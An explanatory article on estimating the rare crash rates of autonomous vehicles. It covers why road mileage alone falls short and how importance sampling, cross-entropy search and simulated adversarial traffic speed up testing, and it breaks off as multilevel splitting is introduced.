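# Estimating Rare Crash Rates of Autonomous Vehicles with Adversarial Traffic and Generative Scenario Models

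## Why can crash rates not simply be measured by driving?

An automated driving system is the combination of sensors, computers and software that drives a car with nobody at the wheel. Its crash rate is the number of crashes of a stated severity (any contact, any injury, any death) per mile it drives. Regulators, insurers and passengers would like to know that rate, preferably before the car reaches the public. Driving many miles and counting crashes works well for measuring the rate of scrapes and dents, but it works slowly or not at all for the serious crashes people worry about most, because even human drivers, the usual standard of comparison, cover enormous distances between them.

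The alternative is to estimate the crash rate in simulation. The *system under test* is the automated driving system whose crash rate is being estimated. Testers usually treat it as a black box, meaning they can observe what it does but not why it does it. A *background agent* is any other road user in the simulation whose behaviour the tester controls, such as a truck, a cyclist or a pedestrian. A *scenario* is a traffic situation with a road layout, starting positions and speeds, and a description of how the background agents will behave. A *rollout* is one simulated drive through a scenario, from start to end.

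The simplest simulators replay recorded traffic. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding cars move but do not react to anything the newcomer does. In *closed-loop simulation*, the other road users respond to the system under test. If it brakes for a car cutting in, the driver behind has to brake too, and may fail to. Many newer simulators generate these responses with a *world model*, a learned generative model that predicts how a driving scene will evolve and outputs the prediction as trajectories, video or other sensor data.

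Any statement about a crash rate must specify the traffic it applies to. The *baseline distribution* is the probability distribution meant to describe ordinary traffic, and the crash rate is defined under it. *Crude Monte Carlo* means drawing scenarios from that distribution, running them and counting the crashes. This is the simulated equivalent of driving around and waiting for crashes, and the same arithmetic applies to both.

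### How many miles a count takes

Let p be the probability of a crash in any one mile, and treat the miles as independent. After n miles with X crashes, the natural estimate of p is X/n. If someone repeated the whole exercise many times, the estimates would scatter around p with a standard deviation (the standard error) of √(p(1−p)/n). Since p is tiny, that is very nearly √(p/n). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error r:

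r ≈ 1/√(np), and therefore n ≈ 1/(p r²).

The product np is the expected number of crashes, so precision depends on how many crashes the tester sees. More miles help only by producing more crashes. A relative standard error of 10 percent takes about 100 crashes of whatever type is being measured, and halving the error takes four times as many.

A rate of 3 crashes per million miles is close to the ordinary American figure. Waymo's safety data page gives a national rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles for 2022, counting crashes reported to the police. (Counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles gives 1.9, because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. A robotaxi fleet's record counts vehicles, so 3.3 is the fair comparison.) Estimating a rate of 3 per million with a 10 percent standard error takes 1/(0.000003 × 0.01), or about 33 million miles, which a large fleet can drive.

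The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, estimated the 2025 death rate at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). At that rate, the same formula gives about 9.1 billion miles for a 10 percent standard error. The true requirement is a little higher because one crash can kill several people, so deaths are not independent. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the tester would know the death rate only to within about 20 percent. Getting within 10 percent would take about 35 billion miles.

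A tester who only wants to show that the rate is below some ceiling needs fewer miles. The chance of driving n miles without a crash is (1−p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Setting this to 5 percent gives np = −ln 0.05, or about 3. So 3/p miles without an event are enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below p. That means one million miles without a crash for the 3-per-million crash rate, and about 273 million miles without a death for the 2025 death rate.

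This zero-event rule requires relatively few miles because it only sets an upper limit on the rate. The true rate could be just under that limit or a hundred times lower. A single event during the test raises the requirement from 3/p to about 4.7/p miles, which for deaths means roughly 430 million miles instead of 273 million.

### The RAND calculation

The claim that self-driving cars need "billions of miles" of testing comes largely from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND in which Kalra and Paddock did this arithmetic for American roads. Google's fleet, then 55 vehicles, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode over six years, with 11 crashes and no deaths. The number of miles needed depended on what a developer wanted to show.

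| What the miles are to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than the human one, after a record with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate is 20% better than the human one (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

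Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, or about 22 million miles a year. It would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Smaller improvements take even more driving to detect, and a death rate 5 percent below the human one would take 215 billion miles, a figure they call "almost ludicrous".

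They also acknowledged treating the human rate as fixed and known, an assumption that understates the miles needed. But the human rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and NHTSA reports a drop from 1.19 in 2024 to 1.10 in 2025. That one-year drop of nearly 8 percent is larger than the 5 percent difference that would take 215 billion miles to detect.

The calculation leaves out everything about a car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, one contributor objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions, which already give some grounds for confidence. The realistic question is then how much driving adds to what a developer could claim beforehand. Strong prior evidence can considerably reduce the driving needed, but for rare crashes that evidence can't come from a modest amount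 of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" and would need other methods, including accelerated testing and simulation. They expected some uncertainty to remain even then.

### What 271 million driverless miles have settled

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, about two hundred times Google's total in the 2016 RAND report. Waymo compares its crashes with a human benchmark for the same cities, adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive. The rates below are crashed vehicles per million miles. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences, and the last column is one over the square root of the count.

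| Crash category | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference | Waymo crashes (approx.) | Relative standard error of Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 183 | 7% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 80 | 11% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 3 | 58% |

Counting crashes has worked for injuries and airbag deployments, which are frequent enough to compare Waymo with human drivers and to estimate Waymo's own rate fairly well. Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are also common enough to compare, and Waymo's rates are 93, 86 and 82 percent lower than those of human drivers, respectively.

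A large fleet can show that its crash rate is below a benchmark long before it can measure that rate precisely. For serious-injury crashes, the human benchmark implies about 58 over the same distance, and Waymo had about three, so there is little doubt that Waymo's rate is lower. But three crashes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. An exact 95 percent interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles, a factor of fourteen.

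Dividing the data by city or crash type can also leave too few crashes to support a conclusion. Waymo's page shows a 100 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta because it had none there. At the human rate, its 8.6 million miles in the city would have produced only about two, and when two are expected, there is about a one in seven chance of seeing none. By the zero-event rule, Waymo would need nearly 14 million miles in Atlanta without a serious-injury crash to have good evidence that its rate is below the human rate. Among crashes that set off an airbag, Waymo had 12 at intersections where the benchmark implies 241, a difference too large to attribute to chance. It had 9 head-on crashes against an expected 13, and that difference is not statistically significant.

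How Waymo's cars compare with human drivers is still unknown for deaths and for freeway driving. Waymo states that it has too few miles to test deaths separately, so it counts them together with serious injuries. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would only just reach the threshold of the zero-event rule. The national rate is a rough guide here because it covers every kind of road. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven few miles on them so far. Quartz (2026), citing a total of over 220 million miles through March, adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. The two totals suggest a pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, more than twice what RAND's hypothetical fleet would cover in a year. At that pace, 9.1 billion miles would still take around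 45 years.

Waymo makes these comparisons itself, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require it to file and that outsiders can check. Human drivers fail to report many crashes, and Waymo corrects for this only in the any-injury category, so the other comparisons are probably biased against the company. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison over roughly 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

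### Why a good record does not replace prediction

Driving data comes too late to inform the decision to deploy a driverless car. To collect 271 million driverless miles, a company must first put driverless cars on the road, and if their crash rate is high, members of the public will be in crashes before the rate is known. Waymo says that its figures are retrospective and that it uses other methods to decide whether a new version is ready.

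The record may also describe a system that no longer exists. RAND's inference assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used", in the words of the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, whom the software engineer Derek Jones quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Developers break that assumption with every software release. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because splitting them would reduce statistical power. This is reasonable for judging the overall effect of the service, but much less helpful for judging the next release. If a new version tripled Waymo's rate of serious-injury crashes, it would still have more than a 40% chance of causing none in its first 25 million miles.

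A new city also breaks the assumption, because the traffic changes while the software stays the same. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that Austin was an exception to the IIHS result. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, so the result there may depend on which crashes an analyst counts. Either way, a record from Phoenix is evidence about Austin only to the extent that the two cities pose similar dangers.

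For evidence about deaths, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put the Waymo system into the simulated scenes. It avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the one who had to respond. These results are encouraging, and obtaining them didn't require the system to have fatal crashes on the road. But they don't give a crash rate, because the test covers only situations in which humans died and leaves out any new kind of crash that the software might cause.

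### Why faster simulation is not enough

A simulator removes part of the difficulty. Simulated miles hurt no one, and a company can run them in parallel and repeat them for every release. Waymo cites tens of billions of simulated miles, nominally more than the 9.1 billion needed for the human death rate.

Simulating 9.1 billion miles at 25 miles per hour amounts to about 41,000 years of driving. Ten thousand simulators, each running ten times faster than real time, would finish in five months and produce one estimate for one release, with a 95 percent interval of 20 percent either way. Even a slightly different release would need a new run. A system ten times safer than a human driver takes ten times as many miles to measure, and some commentators want cars up to a hundred times safer. At 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, crude Monte Carlo needs a trillion miles for the same precision. Faster computers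 reduce the computing time by a constant factor, but it rises again as cars become safer. Faster simulation also doesn't correct errors in how the simulated traffic behaves.

Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, then both at the University of Michigan, named the problem in their 2022 preprint *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. The curse is that the events of interest are so improbable that almost all the available data contain very little information about them. They distinguished it from the older "curse of dimensionality", the rapid growth in the number of possible situations as a problem gains variables. Driving has both problems. In a later version, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), they argue that the popular phrase "long tail" doesn't capture the problem, because the difficulty comes from how rare the dangerous events are and not from the shape of their distribution.

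Liu and Feng's mathematical result concerns training a neural network, which involves repeatedly estimating a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network's parameters, by averaging over a batch of examples. They divide the examples into rare safety-critical ones and ordinary ones, and suppose that the ordinary ones contribute nothing to the gradient on average. Setting those contributions to zero then reduces the variance of the estimate without changing its expected value. Under the further assumption that the squared size of a contribution is unrelated to whether the example is safety-critical, keeping the ordinary examples makes the variance at least 10^r times larger, where the rarity r is minus the base-10 logarithm of the probability p of a safety-critical example. For one-in-a-million events, r is 6 and the variance is at least a million times larger. Liu and Feng call this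 growth exponential, which is correct in terms of r. In terms of p, the factor is 1/p, which is also the factor that increases the mileage needed in crude Monte Carlo.

The result depends heavily on the further assumption. Liu and Feng argue that it holds roughly at the start of training, when the network's parameters are random, and say that the theorem doesn't need it to hold strictly in practice. Still, the gain comes entirely from leaving out ordinary examples that add noise but cancel out on average. If each contributed exactly zero, leaving them out would change nothing.

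A safe mile adds zero to the crash count, so discarding it after the simulation removes no noise and saves no computing time. To save computing time, a tester has to choose beforehand which miles to simulate. The tester can make dangerous situations far more common than they are in ordinary traffic, then scale each crash down by an importance weight, which corrects for how much more likely the tester made it.

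## How does importance sampling estimate a rare event without bias?

Statisticians call this method of making crashes common and then scaling down their count *importance sampling*. If a crash scenario comes up twenty times as often in the test as in ordinary traffic, each occurrence counts as one twentieth of a crash. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, traces the method's use for small probabilities back to nuclear shielding calculations in 1950.

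### The estimator and its one condition

Let x stand for everything random in a scenario, and let f(x) be its probability density under the baseline distribution. Let I(x) be 1 if the system under test crashes in that scenario and 0 if it doesn't. The crash probability is then

p = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx.

The *sampling distribution* is the altered distribution from which the tester actually draws scenarios. Call its density g(x). Multiplying and dividing by g changes nothing:

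p = ∫ I(x) [f(x)/g(x)] g(x) dx.

Read from right to left, the new integral is the average of I(x)f(x)/g(x) over scenarios drawn from g. The ratio w(x) = f(x)/g(x) is the *importance weight*. So the tester draws n scenarios from g, simulates a rollout of each (a "run" from here on), adds up the weights of those that end in a crash, and divides by n:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ).

An estimate is *unbiased* if its average over repeated tests equals the true value under the baseline distribution. The importance sampling estimate is unbiased for any n because each of its terms averages exactly p. The method can treat the car as a black box, because I(x) comes from running the simulation and w(x) comes from two densities that the tester wrote down.

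The division requires g(x) to be above zero wherever I(x)f(x) is above zero. This is the *support condition*, and it means every crash possible under the baseline must also be possible under the sampling distribution. If the test can never produce some kind of crash, the estimate is too low on average by exactly the probability of that kind of crash, and more runs won't fix this. A tester who knows that a scenario cannot end in a crash may leave it out, but this is hard to know for a black box, so it is safer to keep g above zero wherever f is.

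### One crash in a million

Suppose a number X measures how dangerous a scenario is. Under the baseline, X follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and density e^(−x). The car crashes when X exceeds 13.8, which has probability e^(−13.8), or about one in a million. Crude Monte Carlo needs about 100 million runs to estimate this probability with a relative standard error of 10 percent.

Now let the tester draw X from an exponential distribution with rate 1/13.8, which has a mean of 13.8. About 37 percent of runs end in a crash. The weight is

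w(x) = 13.8 e^(−0.928x),

which comes to 0.000038 for a scenario just past the threshold and shrinks as the danger grows. The average crash weighs about 2.8 millionths, and 37 percent of 2.8 millionths is one millionth, as it should be.

The precision depends on the variance of I(x)w(x), the contribution of one run. For a sampling rate λ, integrating the squared weight over the crash region and dividing by p² gives the relative variance per run:

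e^(13.8λ) / (λ(2−λ)) − 1.

The number of runs needed for a 10 percent relative standard error is 100 times this.

| Sampling rate λ | Share of runs that crash | Runs for a 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (crude Monte Carlo) | 1 in a million | 100 million |
| 1/2 | 0.1% | 132,000 |
| 1/13.8 | 37% | 1,850 |
| 1/100 | 87% | 5,700 |
| 1.5 | 1 in a billion | 130 billion |
| 2 or more | 1 in a trillion, or fewer | no finite number |

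With a rate of 1/13.8, the tester needs about 54,000 times fewer runs than with crude Monte Carlo. A lower rate produces more crashes but requires more runs for the same precision. At a rate of 1/100, nearly every run crashes, but most of the crashes come from levels of danger that ordinary traffic almost never reaches. Those crashes get almost no weight, so the estimate depends on the few just above 13.8.

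In the last row, the variance involves the integral of e^(−(2−λ)x) from 13.8 upward. Once λ reaches 2, the integrand no longer shrinks and the integral is infinite. The estimator is still unbiased, because the support condition holds. A tester looking for crashes would not choose a rate of 2, since it makes them rarer. With many variables, though, a tester can cause infinite variance by accident, by making one variable more dangerous while concentrating another in too narrow a range. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, warns more generally against a sampling density whose tails are thinner than those of the baseline.

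### The sampling distribution that would need only one run

Some choice of g has to be the best, and it is easy to write down. Take the baseline distribution conditioned on a crash:

g*(x) = I(x) f(x) / p.

Every scenario drawn from g* ends in a crash and has weight f(x)/g*(x) = p. Each run therefore returns exactly p, so the variance is zero and one run is enough. In the example, g* is the density of 13.8 plus an exponential variable with rate 1. Hesterberg credits the general form of this result to Kahn and Marshall in 1953. If the tester scores each crash, for example by its probability of injuring someone, the best density is proportional to that score times f, so it favours the worse crashes.

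The formula for g* contains p, the number the tester is trying to find. Even a tester who could draw only crashes, in their natural proportions, still couldn't compute p from them, because each crash has the weight p. Writing down g* also requires knowing in advance which scenarios crash the car, and finding that out is much of the point of testing it. But g* is useful as a target. The cross-entropy method, for example, adjusts a distribution from a simple family to bring it as close to g* as it can.

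Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that getting a rare-event probability roughly right takes about e^D runs, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the sampling distribution g from g*. This divergence is the average of the logarithm of g*(x)/g(x) over crashes in their natural proportions. In the example, e^D is about 15 for the rate of 1/13.8 and about a million for crude Monte Carlo, which is the number of runs a tester would expect to need to see one crash. For the rate of 2, e^D is 1.3 trillion, even though the variance is infinite. The estimate only starts to become reliable at about e^D runs, and reducing the error to 10 percent takes more runs.

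### Reading the precision of a test

Testers usually decide when to stop based on the *relative half-width*, which is half the width of the confidence interval divided by the estimated probability. It equals the relative standard error times a constant set by the confidence level, which is 1.96 for 95 percent and 1.28 for 80 percent. The confidence level therefore matters when comparing results. Crude Monte Carlo needs 41 crashes to reach a half-width of 20 percent at 80 percent confidence, which corresponds to a relative standard error of 15.6 percent, but it needs 96 crashes to reach the same half-width at 95 percent confidence.

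A second measure, the *effective sample size*, reflects how evenly the weight is spread. It equals (Σw)²/Σw², the number of equally weighted observations that would give the same precision as the unequally weighted ones. In the example, 1,850 runs produce about 680 crashes, whose weights give an effective sample size of about 95. This is close to the 100 crashes that crude Monte Carlo needs for the same precision, so the advantage of importance sampling is that it gets the equivalent of about 95 crashes from 1,850 runs.

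*Weight degeneracy* occurs when a few weights are much larger than the rest. Owen illustrates it with a software project of ten tasks whose durations are random. The rare event is that the project takes more than 70 days, about four times its average length. Owen first made every task four times as long on average. After 10,000 runs, the effective sample size was 4.9, and one run had 43 percent of the total weight. Owen then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 runs, this gave an estimated probability of 0.000032 with a standard error of about 1 percent. Lengthening the other six tasks had added noise to the weights and done little to make the event more likely.

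The weights average 1 over all possible runs, but not exactly 1 in any one test. Dividing by their sum corrects this, but it usually makes estimates of rare events less accurate, because the sum is dominated by runs without a crash, whose weights otherwise never enter the estimate. When Hesterberg tried it on an event with a probability of 1 percent, using 40 draws at a time, the mean squared error became about 60 times larger, and worse than without importance sampling. A tester who knows the two densities only up to an unknown constant still has to divide by the sum.

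### Defensive mixtures

Hesterberg quotes a 1983 simulation textbook's conclusion that "multidimensional importance sampling is risky", because no practical method guards against a badly chosen g. His remedy is the *defensive mixture*, in which the tester draws a fraction α of the scenarios from the baseline f and the rest from g, so the sampling density is αf(x) + (1−α)g(x). Since this is never less than αf(x), no weight can exceed 1/α. Hesterberg generally sets α between 0.1 and 0.5.

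Mixing in baseline scenarios adds few runs when g is good. In the exponential example, a 10 percent share raises the number of runs from 1,850 to about 2,060. The mixture also prevents infinite variance when g is bad. With a sampling rate of 2, the variance becomes finite and the tester needs about a billion runs.

Mixing in the baseline distribution also protects estimates of other quantities that a tester may want from the same runs. A distribution tuned to one outcome can work badly for another. Hesterberg shifted a normal distribution toward its upper tail, which cut the variance of the estimated tail probability by a factor of 37 but multiplied the variance of the estimated mean by 1,433. A mixture with 10 percent baseline reduced the squared error for the mean from about 16 to 0.1, while the squared error for the tail probability rose by only a tenth.

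But a billion runs is ten times what crude Monte Carlo needs. The guarantee is roughly only that the variance can't be much worse than 1/α times that of crude Monte Carlo, so a test for a one-in-a-million event can meet it and still be useless.

### How an unbiased estimate comes out too low

Suppose the car in the example can also crash because of a second danger, Y, which is independent of X and also exponential with rate 1. X might describe cars cutting in and Y pedestrians stepping off the kerb. The car crashes when either one exceeds 13.8, so the true crash probability is now about two in a million. The tester doesn't know that Y can cause a crash, so they alter X as before and leave Y at its baseline. The estimator is still unbiased because large values of Y can still occur, which satisfies the support condition.

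In 1,850 runs, the tester sees about 680 crashes, all through X. The estimate is about one in a million, with a relative standard error of 10 percent and a good effective sample size. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.8 to 1.2 in a million, which excludes the true rate of two in a million. Only about one such test in 530 includes a crash through Y. That crash has an average weight of 1, compared with a few millionths for a crash through X, and it raises the estimate to about 0.0005 on average, more than 250 times the true rate. The estimates average exactly two in a million over all possible tests, but nearly every test gives about half that, with a narrow confidence interval.

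The usual checks can't detect this because they are computed from the same weights, and the weights that would reveal the problem haven't been sampled yet. Chatterjee and Diaconis object for a similar reason to using the variance measured in a test to judge whether the estimate has settled. A defensive mixture hardly helps either. With α at 0.1, the largest possible weight in this example falls from 13.8 to about 6, but crashes through Y remain as rare as before.

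*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that importance sampling can miss part of the crash probability while its apparent error stays modest. In the case it analyses, a normally distributed variable causes a crash when it is either very high or very low, but the sampling distribution is centred on the high side only. The estimate therefore settles on the probability of the high side alone, even if the low side is more likely. If a crash occurs more than 4.75 standard deviations above the mean or more than 4.275 below it, the low side is more than nine times as likely as the high side, and a typical test would report about a tenth of the true probability. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) explains that the results look as they would if the set of crashes were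 smaller than it is.

Arief and colleagues also saw this happen in a two-variable problem with two separate failure regions and a known answer. A sampler that had found only one region gave an estimate about 50 percent too low, with a reported relative error under 5 percent. In a car-following test with 15 random inputs, the true answer was unknown. They concluded that two of their samplers were too low only because others gave higher estimates, a comparison that a tester running a single sampler could not have made.

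Separate failure regions are probably common in driving. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *A Versatile Approach to Evaluating and Testing Automated Vehicles*, observe that the conditions that make automated vehicles crash generally form a non-convex set, so a scenario halfway between two crashes can be safe. Shifting the sampling distribution toward the likeliest crash can therefore miss other crashes. Owen recommends sampling from a mixture with one component for each way of failing, but notes that this covers only the ways the tester knows of.

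### The first driving applications

In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) applied the method to a car that cuts in ahead of an automated one. They said they were the first to use it to create test scenarios for automated vehicles. Their baseline came from a University of Michigan project in which 98 instrumented cars recorded 403,581 lane changes. They kept the 173,692 in which the car behind was closing on the car that had moved in.

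Three numbers describe each lane change: the speed of the car cutting in, the gap it leaves, and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. Zhao and colleagues used the reciprocals of the gap and the time to collision, so that dangerous values lie in the upper tail. They drew speeds from the recorded data and altered only the distributions of the two reciprocals. The reciprocal of the time to collision roughly follows an exponential distribution, which they replaced with another exponential, as in the worked example. They tested a simulated car with adaptive cruise control and an emergency brake modelled on that of a 2011 Volvo V60. They stopped simulating when the half-width of the 80 percent confidence interval fell below 20 percent of the estimate.

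| Event | Miles with crude Monte Carlo | Miles with importance sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict (the cars come very close) | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Moderate or worse injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

The ratios overstate the benefit of importance sampling because they count miles. In the recorded data, a lane change of this kind occurred once every 7.64 miles. The crude Monte Carlo figure includes the uneventful driving between lane changes, while the accelerated tests simulate only the lane change. Estimating the conflict rate took 364 runs with importance sampling and 5,900 without, a factor of 16. The remaining factor of about 170 comes from skipping the driving between lane changes, which a tester could also do with crude Monte Carlo.

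Zhao and colleagues found that conflicts and crashes call for different sampling distributions. The search mainly changed the gap for conflicts and the time to collision for crashes, because time to collision triggers the emergency brake. They replaced the heavy-tailed baseline distribution for the gap with a thin-tailed one, which looks risky in light of Owen's warning. Cutting the distribution off at a gap of 10 centimetres keeps the variance finite, but very short gaps could still have enormous weights.

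A single smooth curve fitted to all the lane changes may fit the dangerous tail badly, because ordinary lane changes far outnumber dangerous ones. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017) therefore cut the range of each altered variable into pieces and fitted each piece separately, using 18 parameters instead of 4. This let the sampling distribution change both the shape of each piece and its share of the total. If a piece produces no crashes during the search, its share drops to zero and stays there, which can violate the support condition. To prevent this, they suggest a minimum share of, for example, 1 percent.

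To estimate a crash probability of about 7.4 in ten million per lane change, with the same stopping rule as before, the piecewise model needed 7,840 runs on average. The single-curve model needed 12,320, and crude Monte Carlo would need 55 million. The piecewise model was therefore about 7,000 times faster than crude Monte Carlo, or about 1,700 times faster if we include the 24,000 runs used to find its sampling distribution. The one-variable example, where the tester knows exactly where the crashes are, would need about 760 runs at the same precision, so even a well-fitted sampler for a simple manoeuvre is much less efficient than one built with that knowledge.

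With one such lane change every 7.64 miles, a crash probability of 7.4 in ten million gives about one crash per 10 million miles. That rate covers only collisions with a car that has cut in within the past few seconds. The car cutting in holds a constant speed, no third vehicle is involved, and only three starting values are random. At a busy intersection, many road users keep making new decisions, and each decision the tester alters multiplies the weight by another ratio.

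## How is a good sampling distribution found for a black-box driving system?

Nobody can list in advance the combinations of speeds, gaps and decisions that will cause a particular car to crash at a busy intersection. The tester has to run the simulator, see which scenarios turn out badly, and use them to decide where to sample next. Such adaptive methods generally need a *danger score*, a number such as the smallest time to collision that measures how close each run came to a crash. Recording only whether each run crashed is not enough to start from, because the first thousand runs will probably contain no crashes.

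### The cross-entropy method

The tester first picks a family of distributions with adjustable parameters, such as normal distributions with any mean. The aim is to find the member of the family with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from g*, the baseline distribution conditioned on a crash. That turns out to be ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting with crashes as the data. Since there are no crashes to fit at the start, the method begins with near misses and works towards crashes:

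1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the current sampling distribution (the baseline, in the first round), run them and score them.
2. Keep the most dangerous fraction, usually between 1 and 20 percent. The score of the mildest scenario kept is the threshold for this round.
3. Refit the distribution to the scenarios kept, counting each in proportion to its importance weight.
4. Repeat with the new distribution. If the score is time to collision, the threshold falls from round to round until it reaches the level that counts as a crash, and the tester holds it there.
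5. Fix the distribution, draw a fresh batch and compute the weighted estimate.

The weights in step 3 keep the fit focused on the dangerous scenarios that ordinary traffic is most likely to produce. Without them, it would shift towards the most extreme scenarios sampled. The fresh batch in step 5 keeps the estimate unbiased.

This can work quickly, as in the earlier one-variable example, where the car crashes when X exceeds 13.8. Suppose the tester keeps the top 10 percent and uses batches large enough to make sampling noise negligible.

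| Round | Mean of X in the sampling distribution | Threshold | Mean after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 7.6 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 13.8 | 14.8 |

In the third round the top tenth starts at 19.8, which is past the crash threshold of 13.8, so the tester fits the distribution to all runs above 13.8 instead. The final distribution needs about 1,850 runs for a 10 percent relative standard error, as many as the distribution chosen earlier with full knowledge of the problem. The three search rounds, at 1,000 runs each, add another 3,000.

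### Six vehicles on Interstate 80

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied the method to whole driving systems, including one that steered from rendered camera images. They simulated the system under test and five background vehicles on a stretch of Interstate 80, about 2 kilometres long, in Emeryville, California.

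The background drivers were neural networks trained on recordings of real traffic on that road, using generative adversarial imitation learning. In this technique, one network drives, a second is trained to distinguish its driving from the recorded human driving, and the first is trained to make the two harder to distinguish. O'Kelly and colleagues trained several such drivers and fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the 404 numbers in the networks' last layer. Each draw from that distribution gives a slightly different style of driving. These numbers and the vehicles' starting positions, headings and speeds together gave the problem about 500 dimensions.

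The danger score was the minimum time to collision during the run. The table gives the estimated probability, per million runs, that the score falls below each threshold, with one standard error. The system tested here used lidar (laser ranging) and no camera.

| Threshold | 1.3 million crude runs | 100,000 crude runs | 100,000 weighted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
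| 0.15 s | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 100 ± 31.6 | 66.1 ± 15 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

At the rarest threshold, 100,000 crude runs produced two events. The same number of weighted runs cut the variance by a factor of about 2.5, but at the 0.20-second threshold they did not reduce it. The comparison also leaves out the 500,000 runs used in the search (100 rounds of 5,000). If the true rate is near 12.4 per million, using all 600,000 runs for crude sampling would have given a standard error of about 4.5 per million, half that of the weighted estimate, so the search was not worthwhile for this system. For the camera-based system, whose simulations ran about 15 times slower, O'Kelly and colleagues used only 20 rounds of 1,000 runs, and the sampler produced up to 18 times as many dangerous events as crude sampling.

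The gain is modest partly because an event with a probability of 12 in a million is not very rare, and importance sampling helps more as events get rarer. The larger reason is the number of dimensions. Each altered variable multiplies the weight by another ratio, so small changes compound. If a tester shifts 404 independent normal variables by a tenth of a standard deviation each, the effective sample size drops to about 1/57 of the number of runs, and with a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation it drops to one ten-millionth.

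O'Kelly and colleagues therefore restricted the search. The mean of each of the 404 network parameters could move by at most 0.01, their covariances stayed fixed, and the distributions of the starting conditions could take only a limited range of shapes. The main reason was numerical stability, but they also wanted the background drivers to stay reasonably human, since a network moved far from the fitted ones may not drive like any real person. The importance weights would have made such drivers count for almost nothing in the estimate, but the runs would have been wasted, and engineers would have learned little from the crashes. The restriction also kept the sampling distribution far from g*.

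Even so, the search found a recognisable kind of danger, in which the background vehicles boxed the car in and those behind it drove 20 percent faster. Many of the worst events were sideswipes, partly because O'Kelly and colleagues scored danger by the time to collision measured from the centre of the car, which is closer to its sides than to its ends.

All of these random numbers are drawn before the run begins. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) instead changes the distribution at every time step. It multiplies the baseline probability of each action by the chance of a crash after that action, divided by the chance of a crash before it. If those chances were known exactly, every run would end in a crash and the variance would be zero. In practice they have to be estimated as the runs go on, and the paper proves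 that the estimates converge only for problems with finitely many states and actions. In a small grid world with a failure probability of about 0.4 percent, the method needed 552 runs, compared with 19,306 for crude Monte Carlo.

### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* breaks one rare event into a chain of common ones and multiplies their probabilities, so it needs no importance weights. Suppose one drive in ten brings the car within 3 seconds of a collision, one in ten of those brings it within 2 seconds, and so on through six levels, the last of which is the collision itself. The crash probability is then 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

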